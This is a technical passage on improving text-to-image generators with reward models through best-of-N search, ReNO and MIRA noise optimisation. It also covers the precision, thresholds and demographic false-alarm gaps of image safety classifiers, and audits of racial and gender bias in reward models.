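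Other methods use the scores to choose which candidates to try next. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of search. Random search is ordinary best-of-N. Zero-order search tries several starting noises close to the current one, moves to the one whose image scores highest, and repeats. Search over paths adds fresh noise to partly finished images and continues with those that score highest.

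Each search ran on 200 varied prompts with FLUX.1-dev, using enough computation to generate about 96 images per prompt. The table shows results for random search with different scorers. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in the search, graded the results from 0 to 100.

| Scorer used for the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
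| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Searching with either the aesthetic predictor or CLIPScore lowered the score from the other, which Ma and colleagues call "verifier hacking". The losses were only a few percent because every image still came from the unchanged generator. The two more elaborate searches usually raised the scores slightly less than random search.

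A single scorer can do better than the combination. On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images show the requested colours, shapes and arrangements, the score for textures was 0.629 without search. It rose to 0.736 with ImageReward and 0.720 with the combination, but fell to 0.583 with the aesthetic predictor. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) reports a similar pattern with eight scorers and a different type of generator. Each scorer did best on its own measure, and a combination of all eight had the best average rank.

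Comparisons of search methods often count only the generator's network runs and leave out scoring time. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) measured total time instead, with up to 300 seconds per prompt. Plain best-of-N beat three guided search methods with all three generators and on all three benchmarks, partly because the guided methods spent so much time on scoring. Scoring time matters even more with one-step generators. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) saves time by having the scorer use the generator's internal features. In the same total time, this scorer beats a CLIP-based judge by 3.1% for best-of-2 but only 0.5% for best-of-6.

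Flash-BoN makes many rough drafts, picks the best and finishes only that one at full quality. When a vision-language judge scored the drafts from 1 to 10, drafts tied for first place on more than 80% of prompts. Flash-BoN therefore uses these scores to discard half of the drafts, then has the judge compare the rest in pairs.

Searching with ImageReward raised its own score by 270%, compared with 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. These percentages exaggerate the difference because ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary. But ImageReward's score also stopped rising after a few candidates, so Rawal and colleagues suspected that it had converged on a narrow preference. Searching with general vision-language judges raised every measure by 6–14%.

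### ReNO

Best-of-N has to wait for a good image to appear by chance. ReNO (reward-based noise optimization) uses the reward model's gradient to change the starting noise instead. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, describe the following procedure:

1. Freeze the weights of a generator that makes an image in one step, and draw a random starting noise ε.
2. Generate the image and score it with several reward models.
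3. Pass the gradient back through the reward models and the generator to find how each number in the noise should change to raise the score.
4. Add a term that keeps the noise close to its usual length, and move the noise a small distance in the resulting direction.
5. Repeat for 50 steps, and deliver the highest-scoring image from along the way.

If G is the generator, the basic update is

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + η∇[λK(ε_t) + Σ w_i R_i(G(ε_t, p), p)]

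where η sets the step size and the weights w_i balance the reward models. The program also limits the length of the gradient and carries over 90% of the previous step as momentum. The regularising term is

K(ε) = (d − 1) ln‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

for a noise of d numbers. A 512-pixel image typically has a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so K is highest at a length of about 128, which is also the usual length of random noise. With the team's setting of λ = 0.01, stretching the noise to 140 costs 1.4 points. That is a lot when most ImageReward scores lie between −2 and 2. However, K depends only on the length of the noise, so it doesn't limit changes in direction.

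Using a one-step generator keeps the computation manageable because the gradient passes through the network only once. DOODL, an earlier method, took 20 minutes per image with a 50-step generator. ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds on an A100 GPU and needs 15 GB of memory with the small generator SD-Turbo.

ReNO raised SD-Turbo's GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62 and FLUX.1-schnell's from 0.64 to 0.72. People preferred SD-Turbo's images with ReNO to those without it in 77% of comparisons. SD-Turbo's score for object position rose only from 0.07 to 0.12, probably because the reward models measure position poorly.

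Some of these gains don't require gradients. On T2I-CompBench's colour test, SD-Turbo scored 0.55 alone, 0.72 with a selection method called ImageSelect and 0.78 with ReNO, so selection gave about three-quarters of ReNO's improvement.

The choice of reward model also affects ReNO's results. With CLIPScore alone, SD-Turbo's colour score rose to 0.66, but its aesthetic score fell from 5.65 to 5.48. ImageReward alone raised the colour score to 0.77. Combining both with HPSv2 and PickScore raised the colour score to 0.78 and the aesthetic score to 5.70. Researchers have since used ReNO to test reward models. Magid and colleagues check whether the method changes the apparent race or gender of the people shown, and others apply it to requests for unattractive faces.

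### When optimisation ignores the prompt

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) show how noise optimisation can go wrong. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and used a method called DNO to raise the aesthetic score. The resulting image scored highly but didn't show a fly. The aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so the reward didn't favour keeping the fly. When the team rewarded darkness instead, DNO produced almost black pictures, and a requested white cat disappeared.

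Across 45 animal prompts, DNO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 9.04, while best-of-50 reached only 6.11. However, DNO's images matched their prompts less well, with a CLIPScore (multiplied by 100) of 22.96 against 24.07 for best-of-50.

DNO already penalises unusual noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that this can't solve the problem, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their proof covers only a simple linear process, but they also show examples from a real generator.

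MIRA's remedy is to limit the change in the images instead. It maximises

R(I, p) − β × KL(images from the new noise, images from the original noise)

The same starting noise can produce different images here because the sampler adds fresh noise at every step. The exact KL divergence is too hard to calculate, so MIRA estimates it from the generator's predictions at each step. The estimate is rough and, unlike a true KL divergence, can be negative.

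In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80% of comparisons. With the newer generator SDXL and HPSv2 as the reward, the figure was only 56%. MIRA also beat ReNO in 63% of comparisons on SDXL-Turbo.

MIRA raised the aesthetic score only to 5.65 and took five minutes per image. When Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA the same time as best-of-50, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images on 24 of the 45 prompts, no better than chance. MIRA won on 36 prompts when the reward was darkness and 37 when it was brightness. Stable Diffusion 1.5 rarely makes very dark or very bright images by itself, so best-of-50 had few to choose from.

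### Choosing between selection, noise optimisation and retraining

Selection is the best method to try first if the generator already makes a good image every few tries. It works with any scorer, including one that only outputs yes or no, and its effect on the output has a known limit. A developer who can't access the generator's weights can still use it.

Noise optimisation suits a single important image of a kind the generator rarely makes. It needs the generator's weights and a differentiable reward, and preferably a one-step generator. At least one reward model should use the prompt, and a person should look at the result. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that images found by its search methods could serve as adversarial examples against the scorer, and suggests that the weaknesses they reveal could help train a more robust scorer.

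Retraining makes sense when many users need the same improvement. If retraining takes as much computation as generating 10 million images, best-of-16 uses more computation in total after about 670,000 requests, because it generates 15 extra images for each one. Retraining can also teach the generator to do things it otherwise almost never does. But it shifts every user's images toward what the reward model scores highly, and undoing that requires restoring the old weights or training again.

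Fine-tuning a generator once on the selected images does not reliably replace selection at generation time. Xu and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which scored 67.8% on GenEval before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on images that a judge had accepted raised the score to 73.3%, but fine-tuning on random images for the same prompts raised it to 72.9%. Selection at generation time reached 86.0%, and reinforcement learning reached 93.9%. One reason fine-tuning fell short is that about 20% of the training prompts had no acceptable image in four attempts, so the generator learned nothing about the hardest prompts.

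## Blocking unsafe images after generation

Best-of-N always delivers one of its N images, even if all of them are unacceptable, whereas an output filter can withhold them all. The filter checks the finished picture, so it can catch an unsafe image that came from a harmless prompt. But it also blocks some harmless images, and audits have found that this happens more often with pictures of women than of men.

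### From policy to action

A filter starts from a written policy that defines each forbidden category. A safety classifier estimates how likely a generated image is to fall into each category. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system may withhold the image, blur it, generate another one or send it to a person.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier with 13 categories, each with its own score and yes/no flag. Only six categories apply to images, covering self-harm, sexual content and violence. The classifier checks for hate and harassment only in text, so no category covers a racist cartoon without words. The published accuracy figures also cover only text.

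The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If showing one unsafe image does as much harm as wrongly blocking 19 harmless ones, the filter should block any image whose probability of being unsafe exceeds 1/20, or 5%. Developers can set a lower threshold for a more serious category. Some let their customers choose. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) lists the settings of Google's Gemini API: block nothing, block only content with a high probability of being unsafe, block content with a medium or high probability, or block content with a low probability as well.

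When a filter blocks a harmless image, the system can often hide the mistake from the user by generating another image. If the filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless images at random, it blocks two in a row only 0.25% of the time. Retrying doesn't help much when something the prompt asks for triggers the filter, because the next image will probably contain it too.

Some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, must be reported as well as blocked. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes a team that reports it and two automatic checks that detect it, hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, so finding new material requires a classifier. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market and criticises the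 lack of published performance figures. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for the company's own classifier.

### The checker released with Stable Diffusion

An early and widely used output filter came with Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme* explains that the filter compares each finished image with a fixed list of concepts, each with a hand-set weight. The developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

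*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) describes the procedure for version 1.5. (NSFW stands for "not safe for work".) CLIP turns the image into a vector, and the program calculates its cosine similarity with 17 stored text vectors, one per concept. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image. For example, if the threshold for one concept is 0.20, a similarity of 0.21 to that concept blocks the image, however low the other 16 similarities are.

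A longer list of concepts can cause more false alarms. If each of 17 concepts wrongly matched 0.3% of harmless images, independently of the others, the filter would block about 5% of harmless images (1 − 0.997^17).

Users had no policy to compare the safety checker's decisions with. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has only "More information needed" under training data, testing data and metrics. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which describes a way to steer the generator away from inappropriate content, did not use the checker in its evaluation because the checker had a high false-positive rate. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a variant based on that method, returns a flag for each image along with the flagged images themselves, so a developer can review the checker's decisions.

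### Vision-language moderators

Some newer filters take a written policy as input along with the image. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a classifier that Google made by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Its input is the image, one policy and an instruction to answer whether the image violates the policy. Google supplies policies on sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. Developers can write others, but Google didn't fine-tune the model for them.

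The program calculates a score from the probabilities of the two answers. In the simplest case, it is

(p(yes) + α) / (p(yes) + p(no) + 2α)

where α pulls uncertain scores towards 0.5. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75 with α = 0 and 0.70 with α = 0.1. Developers can then set a threshold for each policy.

To train ShieldGemma 2, Google generated about 10,000 images per policy and added 120,000 images from the web. Gemini 2 Flash labelled them using the policies and a few examples, which avoided extensive human annotation. This makes it quick to adapt the classifier to a new policy, but the classifier can also learn Gemini's errors in applying the policy.

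In Google's tests, each with about 500 generated images, ShieldGemma 2 caught about 90% of the unsafe images in each category. GPT-4o mini caught every violent image when given the same policy, but only 40% of the images it flagged were actually violent. Since 32% of the test images were violent, it must have flagged about 70% of the nonviolent ones.

### When few images are unsafe

Unsafe images are probably much rarer among ordinary requests than in these tests, so a larger share of the images a filter blocks would be harmless. Suppose 1% of 100,000 images are unsafe, and a filter catches 95% of the unsafe images and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would block 950 unsafe images and 4,950 harmless ones.

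| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 blocks, or 16%, are right. In general, if a share π of images is unsafe, the filter's recall (the share of unsafe images it catches) is r, and its false-alarm rate is f, then its precision (the share of blocks that are right) is

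πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With the same filter, precision is 68% if 10% of images are unsafe and 2% if 0.1% are. Reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching the last few unsafe images does. If 1% of images are unsafe, perfect recall would raise precision only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 66%.

The last two columns show ShieldGemma 2's false-alarm rates in Google's tests and what its precision would be if only 1% of images were unsafe. Both are calculated from the published figures using the same formula.

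| Category | Unsafe share of the test | Recall | Precision in the test | False-alarm rate | Precision at 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 39% | 89.7% | 87.6% | 8% | 10% |
| Dangerous | 67% | 91.9% | 95.6% | 9% | 10% |
| Violent | 32% | 90.4% | 80.3% | 10% | 8% |

These estimates may be too pessimistic, since test images made to probe a policy are likely to be harder to classify than images from typical requests. But they show why 88% precision in a test doesn't mean that 88% of blocks will be correct in use.

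A classifier's scores also need to be corrected for how common unsafe images are in use. Suppose a classifier was calibrated on a set in which half the images were unsafe, so a score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 that an image is unsafe. If only 1% of images are unsafe in use, the odds for that score become 3 × 1/99, a probability of about 3%.

A second check can clear many of the harmless images that the first one flagged. In the example, suppose a slower classifier reviews the 5,900 flagged images and confirms the flag on 90% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The system then blocks 855 unsafe and 495 harmless images, so its precision rises to 63%. However, it now delivers 145 unsafe images instead of 50.

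People could do the second check, but not for every flagged image on a large service. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026). With the error rates above, a filter would flag 177 million of those images. If each reviewer spent 10 seconds per image and worked 40 hours a week, checking them all would take about 12,000 reviewers.

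### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests of two safety checks, using prompts written to produce forbidden images. One check examines the prompt before generation. The other uses a vision-language model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, to examine the finished image. An automated grader determined which images violated the policy by taking the consensus of 10 judgements.

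| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violated the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations caught by either check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The two checks mostly fail on different images. If their errors in standard mode were unrelated, about 20 violations would get past both, which is close to the actual 27. Using both checks is therefore much better than using the image check alone, which missed 87.

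In thinking mode, the generator reasons before drawing and often turns a forbidden request into a safe picture. The checks caught a smaller share of the remaining violations, perhaps because these were less obvious. But thinking mode produced so few violations that unsafe images got through at about the same rate in both modes, 0.8% and 0.9%. A filter's recall alone therefore doesn't show how safe the whole system is.

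OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports that the new models GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare showed an unsafe image for 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial prompts, respectively, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 1.64% differs from the 0.9% that OpenAI reported for Images 2.0 in its April card, so figures from the two cards shouldn't be compared directly.

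For sexual content, the system with Sunburst blocked 89.1% of prompts and showed an unsafe image for 0.52%. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, it blocked only 10.2% and showed an unsafe image for 2.86%. Most of the other wrongdoing prompts led to safe images.

Neither card reports how often the filter blocks harmless requests, so users can't calculate from these figures what share of blocks is correct. The September card counts every blocked prompt as a success, so a system that blocked everything would get a perfect score on its measure of unsafe images shown.

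### Why a preference score is not a safety score

A preference model can't replace a safety classifier. Its scores only compare images for the same prompt, so there is no fixed score below which an image is unacceptable. If all the images are unsafe, the model still ranks one of them highest. The model also learns to reward images that match the prompt, so it can favour the gorier image if the prompt asks for gore.

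In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested whether scorers prefer the safer of two images. For one group of pairs, they took prompts about crime or shocking and disgusting subjects, had GPT-3.5 remove the one or two most toxic words, and generated an image from each version. For another, they used an image-editing model to cover the unsafe parts of sexually explicit and similar images with fitting objects. Human experts verified the pairs.

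The table shows how often each scorer rated the safer image higher, first excluding ties, then counting them as errors.

| Scorer | Kind | Ties left out | Ties counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Vision-language judge | 100% | 35.3% |
| Gemini Ultra | Vision-language judge | 95.1% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Vision-language judge | 78.9% | 13.4% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Aesthetic predictor | 53.6% | 27.0% |
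| PickScore | Preference model | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Preference model | 41.3% | 18.8% |
| ImageReward | Preference model | 38.7% | 24.9% |
| CLIP | Alignment score | 33.3% | 12.7% |

The three preference models did worse than chance when they scored one image clearly higher than the other. This may be because the unsafe image matches the prompt better, or because covering part of a picture leaves visible marks, rather than because the models favour unsafe content. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt and was close to chance, which fits the first explanation. Whatever the cause, picking the image with the highest preference score would often have meant picking the unsafe one.

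GPT-4o was always right when it had a clear preference, but it had one on only about a third of the pairs. These judges are old, so their scores don't show what current judges can do. Chen and colleagues also trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from six scorers. On average, people ranked the copy trained on Gemini Ultra's feedback safest and the copy trained on HPSv2.1's least safe. The copy trained on an open vision-language model's feedback ranked almost as low as HPSv2.1's.

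Magid and colleagues explain that ImageReward's annotators did rate each image for harmlessness, along with fidelity and match with the prompt, but then ranked the images on overall quality. The model learned one score from these rankings, so better drawing can offset an image's harmfulness. The harmlessness rating also counted psychological discomfort as harm. PickScore carries a further risk, since optimising images for it made them more sexual in tests by Magid and colleagues.

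### Whom the classifiers wrongly block

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. Leu and colleagues tested three classifiers on ordinary photographs of people from two public datasets, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and COCO. They treated all the photographs as safe, so every flag counted as a false alarm.

| Classifier | GCC: women | GCC: men | COCO: women | COCO: men |
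|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's CLIP-based classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN, an image-only network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

If a developer applied LAION's classifier to equal numbers of GCC photographs of women and men, about 45% of the photographs that passed would be of women. The classifier flagged only one of 11,685 images without people. Many of the flagged images of women showed them eating, playing sports or posing for a camera.

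Leu and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image affected the decision. LAION's classifier relied heavily on women's faces, even in a picture that also showed a man with much more exposed skin. Stable Diffusion's checker sometimes reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. On GCC, Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 5.2% of lighter-skinned people and 1.6% of darker-skinned people. Every classifier flagged children or young people most often, and many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies without clothes or in nappies. Each group appeared in different photographs, so clothing, pose and camera distance may explain part of the gaps. They seem unlikely to explain all of the gender gap for LAION's classifier, because it is so large. The audit didn't measure missed unsafe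 images, so it can't show whether the classifiers also miss more of them for some groups.

Unequal errors also affect research that uses these classifiers for measurement. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compares NSFW detection rates in generated images of women and men, and acknowledges that detectors tend to flag women more. Suppose 2% of a generator's images of each sex are explicit, and a classifier catches 95% of them. With the false-alarm rates of Stable Diffusion's checker on GCC, it would flag 7.3% of the images of women and 5.9% of the images of men, although the true rates are equal.

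Tests of commercial filters provide little information about this. OpenAI's September card reports results by category of harm, but neither card reports them by the sex, age or skin colour of the people shown.

### Where a category ends

Some blocks are clear mistakes, such as blocking an image of a doughnut. Whether others are mistakes depends on how the policy defines unsafe content, and in those cases the measured error rate depends on who labelled the test images.

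Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested this with art in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*. They used 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images. They counted all the art as safe, which is a value judgement, since some artists deliberately blur the line between art and pornography.

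| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it seems more permissive towards nudity in general. All three classifiers flagged the same five censored works and passed the same 55. They disagreed on the other 83, so the treatment of those works depended on which classifier the developer chose.

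NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes on WikiArt and 5.5% of the male ones. Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%, while OpenNSFW2 flagged both at about the same rate. Of the 81 WikiArt works that all three flagged, 93% showed at least one woman, but this figure exaggerates the bias because the collection has four times as many female nudes as male ones.

Whether a filter blocks a medical image can depend on how its policy is worded. For its free classifier, OpenAI defines violence as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, with no exception for medicine. Google's policy for ShieldGemma 2 covers "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence". A picture of a doctor stitching a deep cut fits OpenAI's definition but probably not Google's. OpenAI's definition of sexual content, by contrast, does exclude sex education and wellness.

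*UnsafeBench* (2024), another test, contains about 10,000 real and generated images, labelled for 11 kinds of unsafe content, including deception and political content. Google relabelled test images from three of the categories under its own policies, and far fewer then counted as unsafe. Of the images that Google considered free of forbidden violence, LlavaGuard, another vision-language moderator, flagged 87% under LlavaGuard's original policy and 60% under Google's. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 4%. Part of LlavaGuard's apparent error rate is therefore due to disagreement about what should be forbidden.

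Classifiers trained on people's moral reactions to pictures have a harder time separating negative emotion from harm. *Safe Latent Diffusion* used a classifier called Q16, which was trained on images that people had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral). It learned to label images with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate. A news photograph of a massacre could get a low rating because the massacre is immoral, even if publishing the photograph is not.

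*Position* reports that much of the earlier safety research, including *Safe Latent Diffusion*, labelled images as "self-harm" or "violence" only because they contained negative emotions. It argues for separating harmful content from content that developers merely dislike. A filter trained on labels that confuse the two could block the image of the tired doctor in the dim corridor, whereas a preference model would only rank it below the image of the smiling doctor.

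## Testing a reward model for racial and gender bias

The audits of safety classifiers compared women and men in different photographs, so clothing and pose may have affected the results. Auditors can reduce this problem with counterfactual images, matched pictures that differ mainly in one attribute, such as the person's apparent race. Chen and colleagues tested reward models this way in 2024, using edited images of people in 80 occupations. Magid and colleagues added a second test, in which they optimise an image for the reward model's score and check whether the person in it changes.

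### Scoring matched images

Magid and colleagues used three existing datasets. CausalFace has faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people of different groups in the same occupation, and PAIRS covers various professions and settings. The labels describe how the people look, because generated people have no actual race or gender.

The team paired the images with prompts of the form "A photo of a … person". Many of the words, such as "honest", "competent", "poor" and "dishonest", came from psychological research on stereotypes. Others were loaded descriptors, such as "exotic" and "thug", or occupations. PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP then scored the images against these prompts.

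The team standardised the scores for each dataset and model by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A score of 0.2 then means a fifth of a standard deviation above average for every model.

For each prompt, the team fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

For example, suppose an audit has two races and two genders, with race set to 1 for Black people and gender set to 1 for women. The average standardised scores are:

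| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Black | 0.10 | −0.20 |

β₀ is the average for White men, 0.30. β₁ is the gap between Black and White men, −0.20, and β₂ is the gap between White women and White men, −0.10. These effects alone would put Black women at 0, but their average is −0.20, so the interaction β₃ is −0.20. With this coding, β₂ covers only White people. Over both races, women average 0 and men 0.20, so the overall gender gap is twice as large.

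The team also ranked the images within each matched set, with 1 for the highest score, and averaged the ranks for each racial group. Ranks measure how consistent a preference is, while the regression measures its size. A reward model that added 0.01 standard deviations to the White person's score in every set could always rank that person first. With the same addition, the White person's image would win only 50.3% of pairwise comparisons between ordinary candidate images, which also differ in many other ways.

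### Which groups scored higher

HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest across datasets and prompts, with White men above White women. The order stayed the same for negative words such as "dishonest". If the models had only linked White faces with good qualities, negative words should have lowered the rank of those faces. Instead, the models seem to give White faces a higher score regardless of the prompt.

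VQAScore, by contrast, ranked White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. An auditor who averaged over all prompts could miss this pattern, because a gap of 0.2 for "honest" and a gap of −0.2 for "dishonest" average to zero. The racial gaps were smaller for PickScore and CLIP, though CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

Prompts naming occupations produced the largest gender gaps, especially with CausalFace. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps, an average of 27.4 named an occupation, as did 23.4 of the 30 with the largest interactions between race and gender. Interpreting these counts requires knowing what share of all the prompts named occupations. If 80% did, chance alone would put 24 such prompts in the top 30.

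The gaps were smaller with SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and workplaces also show what the person does. In that dataset, words suggesting submissiveness or threat, such as "meek" and "terrorist", produced some of the largest gender gaps. Words about political or religious outlook, such as "liberal" and "religious", produced relatively large racial gaps.

Magid and colleagues then compared the gender gap in scores for each occupation with the share of women in it, using data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The two were correlated, with women's faces tending to score higher for jobs that mostly women do and men's faces for jobs that mostly men do. But the models also scored men's faces higher for a substantial number of jobs in which women are the majority, while they did not score women's faces higher for jobs in which men are the majority.

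### Optimising for the score

The team used the noise-optimisation method ReNO to see what happens when a system searches for the highest score. They ran it for 100 steps with one reward model at a time, on the one-step generators SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

The first test measured whether the images became more sexual. The prompts named a gender and in some cases also a race and one of 35 activities or settings, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". All combinations together give 504 prompts. A classifier labelled each image before and after optimisation, and a second program measured skin exposure:

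skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

where each term is an area in pixels. The team left the face out of the numerator so that a close-up portrait wouldn't count as revealing.

PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase was largest with PixArt-α, at 25 points. Skin exposure also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Some images changed from a clothed person to an undressed one, although the prompts described only ordinary activities. ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor also affected women more than men, but only with SD-Turbo.

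These changes could come from the generator or from ReNO itself, since any strong optimisation can alter an image in unexpected ways. Magid and colleagues therefore included a control objective, called incompression, that uses no training data and so cannot reflect annotators' tastes. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG compression does, and measures how much fine detail each block contains. They describe the control as maximising fine detail, but the formula in their supplement rewards less of it, so it is unclear whether the control increased or reduced detail. PickScore increased sexualisation more than any other objective in the test.

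### Images that change race

The second test used prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". To see whether optimisation changes the person, the team first needed starting noise that produces, for example, a Black female doctor from this prompt. Generators often draw few such images by themselves, so Magid and colleagues searched for the noise as follows:

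1. For each combination of four races, two genders and 15 occupations, generate three reference images with FLUX.1-dev, using a prompt that names the race and gender.
2. Start from random noise and a prompt that names the gender and occupation. Adjust the noise for 200 steps to make the image resemble the references, with CLIP measuring the resemblance.
3. Remove the gender from the prompt and continue for another 200 steps.

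The search sometimes failed, particularly for rarer combinations, so the groups were not equally large at the start.

The team labeled generated images by race and gender using photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. It averaged the CLIP vectors of the photographs in each of eight groups, then assigned every generated image to the group with the most similar average. It labeled images this way before and after running ReNO.

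With HPS, 89.2% of the images that the classifier had labelled non-White became White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images initially labelled White nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of images of women into images of men, and CLIP more than 26%.

Magid and colleagues also ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the score. Images of non-White people then kept the same race more often, and with HPS and ImageReward, more images of non-Black people changed to show Black people. A general drift back to the generator's default can't easily explain this. If a generator draws a White doctor by default, noise chosen to produce a Black doctor is unusual, and almost any change to it might bring back the default, but reversing the objective would not reverse that drift.

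### How far the measurements can be trusted

Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the matched images are not perfect counterfactuals. The people in a set may differ in earrings, facial hair or background. They may also differ in attractiveness, which preference models reward. There is no agreed way to change only a person's race, because race isn't a single visual feature.

Testing a reward model for skin-tone bias on generated faces can give misleading results. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in 210 real photographs and 54 generated images, leaving everything else unchanged. LAION's aesthetic predictor clearly scored darker skin higher on the generated faces. The version it chose as the best of four had skin 26 degrees darker than a random choice, on an angular scale that dermatologists use. On the real faces the difference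 was 0.2 degrees, no more than chance would produce. HPSv2's choices were 14 degrees darker than random on generated faces but 4 degrees lighter on real ones.

On real faces, LAION's predictor and PickScore mostly scored the unaltered photograph highest. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered their scores about as much as changing the skin's lightness did, so the drop seems to come from the editing rather than from skin colour. Only HPSv2's responses differed reliably between racial groups.

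Xu points out that these results neither confirm nor refute the rankings by Magid and colleagues, because skin lightness is only one part of how race appears. Magid and colleagues rejected skin tone as a measure for this reason and because it depends heavily on lighting. But their matched sets are also synthetic, so part of a gap between groups may come from how a generator lights and draws each group. Repeating the scoring test with real photographs would help, although real people are harder to match.

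Searching many comparisons for the largest gap may also turn up a difference that is due to chance. Seven racial groups make 21 pairs, and Xu found an apparently significant difference between the scores LAION's predictor gave East Asian and Indian faces (p = 0.014). A test across all seven groups at once showed no significant difference.

Unequal classifier errors can distort the optimisation tests too, even though the team compared each image with its own starting version. Suppose optimisation makes 10% of the images of each sex more revealing, and the classifier detects 90% of these changes for women but only 40% for men. The measured increases would be 9 percentage points for women and 4 for men, although the real increases are equal. The skin measurement is a useful check because it doesn't depend on what the classifier labels as sexual, and it showed a similar gap.

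Magid and colleagues give no error rate for their race classifier. Random mistakes are very unlikely to explain the 89% figure, especially since White images rarely changed. A systematic error is more plausible. For example, optimisation might brighten the images, and the classifier might mistake lighter faces for White ones. The classifier also uses CLIP, which HPS is built on, so the two could share errors. However, 76% of non-White images also changed with ImageReward, which is built on BLIP.

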